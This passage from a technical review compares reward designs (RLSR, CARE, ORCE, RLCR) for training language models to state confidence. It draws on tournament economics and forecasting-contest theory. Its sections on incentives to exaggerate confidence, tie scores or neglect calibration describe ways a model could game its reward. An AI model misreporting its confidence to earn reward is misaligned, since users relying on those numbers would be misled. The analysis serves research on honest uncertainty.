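AURC counts only errors, so the obvious reward based on it would subtract the rank weight for each wrong answer and give every right answer 0. Luo and colleagues objected that right answers would then provide no direct signal, and that a confident right answer would earn the same as a lucky guess, so nothing would encourage a clear gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

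The formula points to a more serious problem, which they do not discuss. Take one answer with success probability q, and hold the other confidences in the pool fixed. If only errors count, its expected reward is

−(1 − q) × rank weight.

Unless the answer is certain to be right, this is highest at the bottom of the list, so every uncertain answer does best with the lowest confidence. With the plus sign for right answers, the expected reward becomes

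(2q − 1) × rank weight.

Ranking an answer higher raises the model's expected reward if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and lowers it if the answer is more likely wrong.

The same order is best for the pool as a whole under both versions. The rank weights always sum to the number of answers, so the average loss with signs is exactly 2 × AURC − 1, which is lowest when AURC is lowest. Training can still produce different results because each response receives its own reward. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each version on 6,000 HotpotQA questions. The version that also rewards right answers separated the confidences of right and wrong answers more widely, both on the training questions and on 500 new ones.

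The reward depends only on the rank of the confidence, so the confidence does not need to be a probability. Luo and colleagues also trained models with the stated number replaced by either the average log-probability of the response's text or the share of the 32 responses to a question that gave the same answer. This is a practical advantage over RLCR, which needs a number between 0 and 1 that makes sense as a probability.

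### What RLSR achieved

Luo and colleagues measured how well the trained models separated right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA questions that all the models they compared had answered correctly or all had answered wrongly, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison.

| Average confidence | Correctness only | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
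| Wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

The size of the gap depends on the scale of the confidence numbers, which should not matter by the logic of RLSR. A model could average 0.45 on right answers and 0.39 on wrong ones and still order them perfectly. AURC is better evidence, and on the HotpotQA tests it was 0.44 for RLSR and 0.51 for RLCR. However, RLSR was less well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.24 compared with 0.05 for RLCR. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a tension between the two goals, because perfect calibration and perfect selection coincide only if every right answer has a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer 0.

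They then simulated a hospital's use of the models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models, trained on HotpotQA, answered between 57% and 59% of the questions correctly. For each model, the researchers found the lowest confidence threshold at which accepted answers were at least 75% accurate on 1,272 validation questions, then applied it to 1,273 test questions.

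| Measure | Correctness only | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | none reaches 75% | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Validation coverage | – | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Validation accuracy | – | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| Test coverage | – | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Test accuracy | – | 72.2% | 78.9% |

The model trained on correctness alone never reached the target, because even its most confident answers were right only 66.6% of the time. RLCR reached it on the validation questions but not on the test questions, and RLSR reached it on both. Luo and colleagues present RLSR as the only method that meets the target with reasonable coverage.

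This result rests on very few answers. The percentages imply that RLCR accepted 18 test answers, 13 of them right, and that RLSR accepted 38, 30 of them right. If one more of RLCR's 18 answers had been right, its accuracy would have been 77.8%, above the target. Although RLSR accepted about twice as many answers, it would still have sent 97% of the questions to a doctor.

All 38 answers also had a confidence of exactly 1.0. No threshold could separate the 30 right answers from the 8 wrong ones, so a user who wanted 80% accuracy would have had to reject every answer. A reward based on rank does not by itself stop a model from giving its best answers the same confidence.

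### CARE: a threshold for each tolerance

Rodriguez and Rohrbach designed their method, CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation), around coverage at risk and this problem of ties. They also object that RLSR discards useful information, since it treats a pair of neighbouring answers the same way whether their confidences differ by 0.01 or 0.3.

CARE uses a smaller pool than RLSR. In the mathematics training, each graphics processor handles 12 questions with 32 responses each and compares those 384 responses with one another. The algorithm sorts them by confidence and, for a given risk tolerance, finds the largest set of top answers whose error rate stays within it. The lowest confidence in that set is the threshold. Each answer then receives a reward equal to the squared distance between its confidence c and the threshold τ:

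right answer: +(c − τ)² above the threshold, −(c − τ)² below it
wrong answer: −(c − τ)² above the threshold, +(c − τ)² below it.

With a threshold of 0.5, a right answer gets a reward of 0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and −0.04 at a confidence of 0.3. CARE repeats this for seven tolerances (0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%) and weights them equally.

This example has ten answers, listed from most to least confident: right at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, wrong at 0.80, right at 0.75 and 0.70, wrong at 0.60, right at 0.50, and wrong at 0.40 and 0.30. The table shows two neighbouring answers at three of the tolerances.

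| Tolerance | Answers accepted | Threshold | Reward for the wrong answer at 0.80 | Reward for the right answer at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0.85 | +0.0025 | −0.0100 |
| 20% | 6 | 0.70 | −0.0100 | +0.0025 |
| 25% | 8 | 0.50 | −0.0900 | +0.0625 |

The wrong answer does no harm to a user who tolerates no errors, because it is below that user's threshold. Users with looser tolerances accept it, and its penalty grows with its distance from the threshold. Across the three tolerances, the wrong answer's total is negative and the right answer's is positive, which encourages the model to swap their order.

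Rodriguez and Rohrbach object that per-answer rewards push confidence towards 0 or 1, where it carries no information about how answers compare. This is true of any single rollout, but RLCR's expected reward is highest when confidence equals the success probability. Their own coverage reward has a stronger pull towards the extremes. With a fixed threshold, its formula gives the highest expected reward to a confidence of 1 when the success probability is above 0.5 and to a confidence of 0 when it is below, so something else has to keep the confidence values distinct.

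### Two terms for varied confidence

CARE therefore includes two more rewards, which ignore correctness and encourage the model to use many different confidence values. The entropy reward divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 equal bins. A response gets a positive reward if few others fall in its bin and a negative one if the bin holds more than 1% of the responses. The uniqueness reward depends on how many other responses in the pool have a confidence within 0.01 of this one's, and is highest when none do. If a quarter of the 384 responses state a confidence of 0.9, each gets the lowest possible entropy reward, −1, and a uniqueness reward of about 0.5. A response with no others within 0.01 gets an entropy reward of about 0.55 and a uniqueness reward of about 0.99.

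These terms exist because coverage at risk can collapse when a model states few distinct confidence values. On Big-Math-Digits, a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers, the model trained only on correctness stated four different confidences. At every confidence threshold, between 33.8% and 35.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, so its coverage was zero at every error tolerance up to 30%.

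In CARE's full reward, correctness and the required format each have a weight of 0.5. The Brier score, the entropy reward and the uniqueness reward each have a weight of 0.1, as do the seven coverage rewards combined. CARE is meant to improve on the Brier score, which scores each answer separately, but Rodriguez and Rohrbach kept it partly because the coverage rewards can be noisy early in training. Removing the Brier score lowered C@5 on the mathematics tests only slightly, from 42.4% to 40.3%, while removing the coverage rewards lowered it to 16.3%. Removing either the entropy or the uniqueness reward also lowered C@5.

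### What CARE achieved

The main result is on mathematics, where C@5 was 0.8% with RLCR and 42.4% with CARE. Both figures are averages over three test sets for Qwen2.5-7B, and both models had 73.1% accuracy. The other trained models that stated a confidence, including a rerun of RLSR, had a C@5 of zero. A separate classifier, trained only to predict whether the model's answers are right, reached 33.6%, but it requires running a second model for every answer.

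The size of this rise depends heavily on the chosen tolerance.

| Risk tolerance | Coverage with RLCR | Coverage with CARE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| 10% | 32.9% | 52.9% |
| 20% | 57.0% | 76.4% |
| 30% | 91.2% | 91.4% |

CARE and RLCR have almost equal coverage at a tolerance of 30%, but at 5% RLCR has almost none. Part of the difference at strict tolerances comes from ties. RLCR's confidence scores were all round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, so a few errors at its highest score are enough to rule out every threshold. But CARE also ranked its answers better. Its AUROC on the mathematics tests was 0.84, compared with 0.68 for RLCR, and ties don't push AUROC to near zero as they can with coverage.

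After training on HotpotQA, C@5 on new questions from the same set rose from 34.7% with RLCR to 74.7% with CARE. The improvement was smaller on six test sets of other kinds, where C@5 rose from 12.3% to 23.6%.

Results were more mixed with a second model, Gemma 4 E2B. On mathematics, C@5 was 0.7% with CARE and zero with RLCR, so the headline gain almost disappeared. At a tolerance of 10%, however, coverage was 37.7% with CARE and still zero with RLCR. After training on HotpotQA, CARE raised C@5 on that set from zero to 58.2%, but lowered it on the other test sets from 7.8% to 5.0%. CARE seems to help in general, but the tolerance at which it helps depends on the model.

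Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested whether a developer can train for order first and fix calibration later. They fitted a two-parameter correction to each model's confidences, using 1,000 training problems for mathematics and 500 questions for HotpotQA. The correction keeps the order, so coverage does not change. After correction, calibration error on the mathematics tests was 0.125 for CARE and 0.087 for RLCR, and on HotpotQA it was 0.08 for CARE and 0.02 for RLCR. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, CARE was slightly better than RLCR after mathematics training and equal to it after HotpotQA training, but both models had errors above 0.2. The correction is useful but does not fully fix calibration, and it needs questions with known answers.

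### ORCE: a separate step for confidence

In RLSR and CARE, the same reward trains the answer and the confidence. *ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can reduce accuracy, because training for better confidence interferes with how the model answers. Its method produces the answer first and keeps it fixed. A second step then takes the question and the answer and states a confidence, so training this step does not directly affect the answers.

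In ORCE, Li and colleagues sample several answers to estimate how likely a response is to be correct, then train the confidence step to give higher numbers to responses with higher estimates. RLSR and CARE instead use whether one sampled answer was right, so a lucky guess on a hard question counts as a full success.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach describe the measure behind this as Spearman's rank correlation between confidences and success rates. To compute it without ties, one ranks n items on both quantities, takes the difference d between each item's two ranks, and calculates

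1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation between success rates and stated confidences is 1 when their orders agree completely and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Suppose four questions have success rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model states confidences of 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The first two confidences are in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.8. If the model had stated 0.7 for the second question, the correlation would be 1, so 0.7 is the better confidence. ORCE uses such comparisons to pair a preferred confidence with a rejected one, and trains the confidence step to make the preferred one more likely.

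Rodriguez and Rohrbach object that a correlation over a whole set weakens the signal for each answer. By the correlation formula, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.2 in a set of four, but only about 0.0000002 in a set of 400. A designer could scale up these differences, or use only their direction to choose the preferred confidence, so whether the objection holds depends on how training uses the differences.

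Li and colleagues report better calibration and error prediction on reasoning and knowledge questions, with accuracy largely unchanged. Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested the correlation as a reward in their own set-up, and the resulting model had the highest accuracy on mathematics, 75.0%, but a C@5 of zero. They left out the separate confidence step to compare the rewards alone. Their result counts against using this correlation as a reward in joint training, but it does not show how well ORCE itself would do on the same tests.

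## What economics predicts when reward depends on rank

Economists have studied pay that depends on rank for more than forty years, mostly to explain promotions and bonuses. They found that it can motivate people as well as pay for individual output does, but that it also gives them reasons to hurt rivals, gamble or misstate what they know. A sceptic of ranking rewards would expect similar distortions in a language model. The more closely a ranking of confidences resembles a contest between people, the more justified that expectation is.

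### The basic model of a contest

A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though their skills have hardly changed. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) proposed that the president's salary is a prize whose main purpose is to make everyone in the junior ranks work harder for a chance to win it.

In the simplest version, two workers compete. Each worker's output is effort plus random noise, and the employer sees only the output. (Lazear and Rosen speak of investment in skill, but the mathematics is the same.) The worker with the higher output receives the prize W₁ and the other receives W₂, however close the result. More effort raises the chance of winning but costs the worker more and more. If both workers have the same costs, they settle on the same effort, at which

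(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = marginal cost of effort.

Here g is the probability density of the difference between the two workers' noise. A little extra effort changes the result only when the contest would otherwise have been very close, and g(0), the density at zero, measures how often that happens.

Suppose each worker's noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 4 units. Then g(0) is 1/(2σ√π), or 0.0705. Prizes of $171 and $29 differ by $142, so one more unit of effort is worth $142 × 0.0705, or about $10. If an effort of e costs the worker e²/2 dollars, the marginal cost is e, and both workers choose an effort of 10. Each wins half the time, receives $100 on average and bears a cost of $50.

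The prizes affect effort only through the gap between them. If the employer halves the gap, effort falls to 5. Effort also falls to 5 if the noise doubles, because luck then decides more of the contests. A plain wage of $10 per unit of output would produce the same effort and the same average pay as the two prizes. Lazear and Rosen prove that this equivalence holds generally for workers who don't mind risk. An employer may still prefer a contest when it is easy to see who did better but expensive to measure how much each person produced.

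### When a comparison helps

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concludes that competition is useful only as a way to extract information. If demand collapses in a region, for example, all its salespeople sell less, so one person's low sales reveal little about effort. Comparing those sales with colleagues' sales reveals more, because the collapse reduced theirs too. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, list this automatic adjustment to changes that affect everyone among the main advantages of basing pay on relative performance.

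Without a common shock, the comparison adds noise. In the example above, each worker's own luck has a variance of 16, and the difference between two workers' outputs has a variance of 32 because it includes both workers' luck. If a shock with a variance of 48 hits both workers equally, the variance of each worker's output rises to 64, while the variance of the difference stays at 32. By this calculation, which follows Lazear and Rosen's treatment of common errors, the difference between outputs is less noisy than a single worker's output only if the common shock varies more than individual luck does. In language model training, an unusually hard batch of questions would be a common shock.

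A pay scheme can do better than a straight comparison if it weights the rival's result by how much that result reveals about the worker's own actions. A pure ranking cannot adjust the weight in this way. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture (2016), explains that even a noisy signal is valuable if it adds information about what the worker did. The lecture also warns against removing the effect of every common shock from pay. Oil executives should respond to the price of oil when they plan investments, and pay that filters out the price would weaken their reason to do so.

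### Sabotage

A contestant can win by lowering a rival's output instead of raising their own. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, shows that when pay depends on how workers compare with each other, a smaller gap between high and low pay reduces this uncooperative behaviour. Narrowing the gap somewhat is therefore efficient, even though it weakens the incentive to work.

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) measured both effects in a laboratory, since saboteurs in real workplaces hide what they do. Three players competed for one winner's prize. Each chose how much effort to put into raising their own output and how much sabotage to use to lower the output of both rivals. Both were costly, and sabotage cost more. In the paper's model, self-interested players set effort at 7/24 of the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes, and sabotage at 1/12.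 With a gap of 120, effort would be 35 and sabotage 10, so the three players together would produce 105 units and destroy 60.

The experiment had 336 students play five versions of the game. As the theory predicts, both effort and sabotage rose with the prize gap. But the players didn't act purely out of self-interest, since sabotage fell when the instructions called it "sabotage", and also when players could message one another and the person who set the prizes.

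Expecting sabotage can also reduce effort. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) paid 160 students to address and stuff envelopes for half an hour. The basic pay was $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. When only the experimenters judged the work, a $25 bonus for the best of eight workers raised output by about 1.1 envelopes per person. When rivals' counts and quality ratings also affected the result, output fell by about 2.5 envelopes, to below the level without a bonus. Only 60% of these workers expected their rivals to report their output correctly. The others' distrust was justified, because rivals credited one another with about two envelopes fewer than an independent postal worker did.

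### Gambling and giving up

Lazear and Rosen assume that workers can choose their effort but not the size of their noise. Hans Hvide dropped this assumption in a 2002 paper on risk-taking in tournaments and found that contestants take a lot of risk and make little effort. This can suit both contestants, as the formula for effort shows. If both workers in the example double their noise, each still wins half the time and receives $100 on average. But effort falls from 10 to 5, so the employer pays the same prizes for half the output, while the cost of effort to each worker falls from $50 to $12.50.

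A worker who is behind has even more reason to take risks. Suppose one worker's average output is 10 units below the other's. If both have a standard deviation of 4, the weaker worker wins about 4% of the time. Switching to a riskier method with the same average but a standard deviation of 12 raises that chance to about 21%. Under a wage per unit of output, the switch would not raise the worker's average pay.

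Fund managers face a contest of this kind, because investors move money towards the funds with the best annual results. Brown, Harlow and Starks studied 334 growth-oriented mutual funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that those behind at mid-year increased their volatility more in the following months than those ahead. In 2001, Jeffrey Busse reported that the pattern disappeared when he measured volatility with daily returns instead of monthly ones, which weakens the evidence from funds.

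A contestant who is far behind may also stop trying. For the worker who is 10 units behind, the density of the noise difference is about a fifth of its value at zero, so with the same prizes, one more unit of effort is worth about $2 instead of $10. The stronger worker's incentive is equally weak, because slightly less effort is unlikely to make that worker lose.

Lazear and Rosen show that contests between workers of different ability are inefficient for this reason. When employers pair workers at random, one type generally works too hard and the other too little. Employers can avoid this by sorting workers into leagues or, if they know who is stronger, by giving handicaps. Even equal workers may give up if luck matters too little. With a standard deviation of 2 in the example, the employer would need prizes of about $135 and $65 to make an effort of 10 worthwhile at the margin. A worker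 who made no effort would still receive $65, which is more than the $50 that a worker who made an effort of 10 would have left, on average, after subtracting the cost of that effort.

### Restraint among rivals

Contestants can also agree, openly or tacitly, to make less effort. If both workers in the original example made no effort, each would still win half the time and receive $100 on average, without the $50 cost of effort. The employer would get nothing. Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants do not communicate or collude. Even if they could collude, each worker would be tempted to break the agreement, because a small effort against an idle rival raises the chance of winning.

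In a 2005 study, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul found that fruit pickers on a British farm held back when picking faster would reduce their coworkers' pay. At first, the farm paid less per kilogram as the average productivity of the workers in the field rose. After it switched to an ordinary piece rate, the average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher. Under the relative scheme, pickers had held back more when they worked beside friends. They had held back only when they could see one another, which suggests that they were keeping to a shared understanding, since workers who simply cared about the others would also have held back unseen.

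### Work that nobody measures

People whose pay depends on one part of their work tend to neglect the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment of this problem. In his 2016 lecture, Holmström illustrates it with a salesperson whose sales are easy to count but whose effect on the firm's reputation is hard to judge. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, a high commission leads the salesperson to spend less time on reputation. The employer may therefore do better with a low commission, even though the sales figures are perfectly accurate. If reputation can't be measured at all and each hour spent on one task is an hour taken from the other, the best commission is zero.

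In two of the lecture's examples, people cheated to improve their measured results. Under pressure to sell more products, some managers at the bank Wells Fargo opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where rewards for schools depended on test results, an investigation found cheating at 44 of 56 schools, and 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

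Neither case depended on rank. A strong reward for any narrow measure can lead people to neglect unmeasured work, so per-answer rewards call for caution too. Sabotage and restraint, by contrast, benefit people only when one person's result affects another's reward.

### Forecasting contests

A model that states its confidence is forecasting whether its own answer is correct. Contests between forecasters are therefore a closer comparison than contests between workers, since forecasters also compete by choosing a number. Many real forecasting contests add up each forecaster's scores under a proper scoring rule and give a prize only to the one with the best total.

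A prize for the best score rewards exaggeration. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 0.95 instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. Exaggerating worsens the first forecaster's expected score but gives them a much better chance of the prize.

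Exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of winning even when all the forecasters hold the same belief. In an example from the 2018 version of the paper, every forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.9. If ten of them report 0.9, they tie and each has a 10% chance of winning. If one reports 0.95 instead, that forecaster wins outright 90% of the time. The same version shows that a forecaster who reports the exact true probability can have no chance of winning. If one rival reports 0 and another reports 1, one of them always scores better on that event.

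Contestants do respond to these incentives. Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, holds an annual contest to predict the results of the American college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries. He searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, rather than the most accurate one.

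Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule has only a limited number of possible results, while forecasters can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the truth. They restore honesty with a lottery. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

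1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − average score of the others).

Here the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, which is strictly proper. A forecaster's report affects only their own score in this formula, so reporting honestly gives them the best chance of winning. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if they report honestly and 49.4% if they report 0.95.

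Kilgour and Gerchak's paper *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* introduced the idea of subtracting the others' average, using it for payments instead of prizes. Dividing by the total of all scores instead can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. In an example from the 2018 version, two forecasters both believe 0.9 and the chance of winning is proportional to the score. One of them can raise that chance from 50% to 50.9% by reporting 0.8. The total score is lower when the unlikely outcome occurs, so each extra point in that case adds more to the chance of winning.

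This design makes honesty the best strategy, but the better forecaster often loses the lottery. In the same two-person example, the forecasters' chances of winning differ by only about one percentage point. Witkowski and colleagues reduce this problem by running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honesty remains strictly best only if information about one event doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the others.

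The harm from exaggeration also depends on how the forecasts are used. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average is more accurate when the forecasts are exaggerated than when they are honest, although better methods of combining forecasts usually beat simple averages. Exaggeration does no harm in selective prediction as long as it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence and creates no ties.

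The lottery shows that forecasters can be compared without losing their reason to be honest, as long as the comparison doesn't change which report is best. GRPO, the training algorithm, similarly subtracts the average reward of a question's rollouts, so it doesn't turn a per-answer reward such as RLCR into a contest for first place. Its optional division by the standard deviation is less safe, because the standard deviation, like the total score, depends on the outcomes.

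### From contests to ranked confidence

RLSR, the AURC-based reward of Luo and colleagues, resembles a contest because it depends on rank. A higher rank raises the stake, which is the amount a response gains if its answer is right and loses if it is wrong, so a high rank is not rewarded in itself. In a pool of four, the stake is 2.083 for first place and 0.25 for last place. The next table compares RLSR with the two kinds of contest.

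| | Contest between workers | Forecasting contest | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the contestant chooses | Effort | A probability | A confidence, along with the answer |
| Direct cost of the choice | Rises with effort | None | None for the confidence |
| What determines rank | Effort and luck | The report and the outcome | The stated confidences alone |
| What a high rank brings | A larger prize | A prize | A larger stake |
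| Who benefits from a high rank | Everyone | Everyone | Answers more likely right than wrong |

The stakes help sort answers by quality. In Lazear and Rosen's model, strong and weak workers don't separate into different leagues by themselves, because everyone prefers the league with the better workers and the higher average prize. Weak workers stay out only if the gap between winning and losing in that league is large enough. RLSR has such a gap, since first place offers both the largest possible gain and the largest possible loss.

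Under the RLSR formula, moving from last place to first in the pool of four changes the expected reward by (2q − 1) × 1.833, where q is the answer's probability of success. An answer with a success probability of 0.9 gains 1.47 and one with 0.6 gains 0.37, while one with 0.3 loses 0.73. The incentive to rank first is therefore strongest for the answers most likely to succeed, and it becomes a disincentive for those more likely to fail than succeed. A reward for the highest confidence alone would not create this difference, because claiming certainty would maximize the reward for every response.

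Some pressure to exaggerate remains, since an answer with a 0.6 probability of being correct, taken on its own, also does best in first place. This is because a larger stake raises the expected reward whenever the odds are favourable, whereas a forecaster in a contest exaggerates to get past a rival.

Effort can raise the reward because better reasoning can make a right answer more likely. At a given rank, the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is twice the stake. This resembles a variant that Lazear and Rosen consider, in which a worker wins the higher prize by beating a fixed standard instead of a rival. In the pool of four, the gap would be 4.17 in first place and 0.5 in last place. The incentive to get an answer right is therefore strongest where confidence is high, which affects effort on hard questions.

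Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method, CARE, is closer to this variant, with its threshold serving as the standard. Unlike a pure contest, which ignores the margin of victory, CARE also counts the distance from the threshold. The threshold is not entirely fixed, because it depends on the pool. At a risk tolerance of zero, a single very confident error can raise it for every response.

### Where the analogy fails

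Several of the distortions, most clearly sabotage, depend on features of human contests that RLSR lacks. Training samples each response separately, so one response cannot change another's text or make its answer wrong. It can only push the other response down the list. Losing a place always hurts a worker, but under RLSR a response that loses first place gets a smaller reward if its answer is right and a smaller penalty if its answer is wrong.

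In a contest with fixed prizes, workers who all reduce their effort still share the same prize money. RLSR's total reward isn't fixed, and a model gets less of it by giving all its answers the same confidence than by ranking them correctly. With two right and two wrong answers in the pool, identical confidences give an average reward of zero, while the best order gives 0.58.

There is also less reason to gamble under RLSR. Someone far behind in a contest takes risks because a bad loss is no worse than a narrow one. Under RLSR, a confident wrong answer loses as much reward as a confident right answer earns. An answer equally likely to be right or wrong has an expected reward of zero wherever it is ranked, so ranking it higher adds risk without raising the average reward.

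The prediction that unmeasured work gets neglected applies better to AI training, and RLSR's poorer calibration is an example. The mechanism is simpler than the one Holmström and Milgrom describe, because calibration doesn't have to compete with ranking for the AI's time. RLSR just doesn't reward calibration, whereas CARE rewards it directly by including a small Brier score.

Models also differ from human contestants, who can study their rivals and plan ahead, as the Kaggle winner did. A model writes each response without seeing the rest of the pool. Training reinforces whatever earned more reward in earlier samples, so a distortion can grow only if it has already appeared in those samples and raised the reward. This gives some protection against elaborate schemes but very little against exaggeration, which only requires the model to write a higher number.

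The most important difference between human contests and training is that human rivals have separate interests. In training, one model writes every response in the pool, and every response's reward contributes to the same update. If higher confidence in one response moves it above another in the ranking, the model as a whole may gain nothing. Economists' predictions about rivalry therefore apply only to the extent that training treats each response as a separate contestant.

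## Whether honest probabilities already give the best order

Supporters of per-answer rewards can respond to the case for ranking rewards by pointing out that a model stating its true success probabilities already puts its answers in the best possible order. This is easy to prove, but it applies only to a perfectly trained model. The disagreement is about imperfectly trained models.

### The proof

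An answer with success probability q is wrong with probability 1 − q. In a pool of N answers, the expected AURC is therefore

(1/N) × sum of [rank weight × (1 − q)].

Rank weights grow with confidence. If an answer with a lower q ranks above one with a higher q, swapping the two changes the expected AURC by

−(1/N) × (difference in rank weight) × (difference in q),

which is always a reduction. Every order that doesn't follow q contains such a pair, so the best order is the one sorted by q. (Answers with equal q can go in any order.) This is a case of what mathematicians call the rearrangement inequality. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper about errors that differ in cost, includes the result for AURC.

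If four answers have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, ranking them by confidence in that order gives an expected AURC of 24.2%. Swapping the top two raises it to 29.2%.

The proof requires only that the weights grow with rank, so it also covers RLSR and the gentler weights that Traub and colleagues prefer. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) cites a 2008 result by Clémençon and colleagues that AUROC has the same best order. The honest order is even best at each coverage separately, because the k answers with the highest q have the fewest expected errors of any k answers.

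The best order discussed so far is the best one available before anyone knows which answers are right. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* instead defines the ideal order with hindsight, placing every right answer above every wrong one. If the four outcomes in the example are independent, the hindsight order has an average AURC of 17.7%. An honest model cannot reach that average without more information, so part of its excess AURC comes from chance rather than poor ranking.

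### What calibration leaves out

RLCR's expected reward is highest when confidence equals q, so a model that fully optimizes it also ranks its answers as well as possible. The same is true of any strictly proper scoring rule. The ranking is the best possible only among models with the same answers and the same information, because q depends on what a model can know. Even if two models are both honest, one that can check its own arithmetic will state more varied probabilities and rank its answers better than one that can't.

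Calibration alone guarantees much less. To see why, group the answers by stated confidence c, and write π for the share of right answers in each group. The Brier score is the sum of two parts, each averaged over all answers:

calibration: (c − π)²
refinement: π(1 − π).

Lower is better for both parts. Refinement improves when the confidence separates answers that are usually right from answers that are usually wrong. The table gives both parts for a model whose q is 0.9 for half of its answers and 0.5 for the other half.

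| Confidence when q = 0.9 | Confidence when q = 0.5 | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The constant confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, so the Brier score penalizes it only through refinement.

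The third row is a bigger problem for supporters of per-answer rewards. Halving the honest confidences gives a worse Brier score than the constant confidence but a much better order. So when two models are both imperfect, the one with the better Brier score can be worse at ranking.

Real models with the same calibration error can also differ in how well they rank answers. On mathematics, Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a separate classifier that they trained to predict whether each answer was right. Both had a calibration error of 0.10, but AUROC was 0.67 for RLCR and 0.78 for the classifier.

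### Whether confidence drifts to 0 and 1

Rodriguez and Rohrbach object that per-answer rewards push confidence towards 0 and 1. They accept that a model would ideally give a confidence of 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, but say real models cannot do this.

For a single observed answer, the push is real. Under the Brier score, a small increase in confidence changes the reward at a rate of 2(1 − c) if the answer is right and −2c if it is wrong. Averaged over the two outcomes, the rate is

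2q(1 − c) − 2(1 − q)c = 2(q − c),

which is zero at c = q. With both at 0.7, right answers push the confidence up at a rate of 0.6 in 70% of cases, and wrong answers push it down at a rate of 1.4 in the other 30%. The two cancel exactly.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish confidence in a single finished response, which is ideally 1 or 0, from confidence in a question, which is ideally the model's success rate over repeated attempts. They prove that when a model gives one confidence per question, its expected Brier score is the squared difference between that confidence and the success rate, plus a variance that doesn't depend on the confidence. A model that judges its own answer falls between the two cases, because it has seen the answer but usually can't be sure it is correct.

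Trained models don't show the predicted pattern either. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's own histograms for mathematics, RLCR almost never gives a very low confidence, and most of its values are high round numbers. In the HotpotQA comparison by Luo and colleagues, RLCR's average confidence is near the middle of the scale for both right and wrong answers.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that a common training step, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, pushes confidence to the extremes even under a proper scoring rule. They invented 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes", and trained a minimal model to state the probability under the logarithmic score. With the division, the model learned to state 0.99, the highest available value, for every category with a rate above one half, and 0.01, the lowest, for every category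 below. Without the division, calibration error fell from 0.239 to 0.002 and AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.82.

The same thing happened when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect cells. Removing the division lowered calibration error from 0.292 to 0.036 and raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.72.

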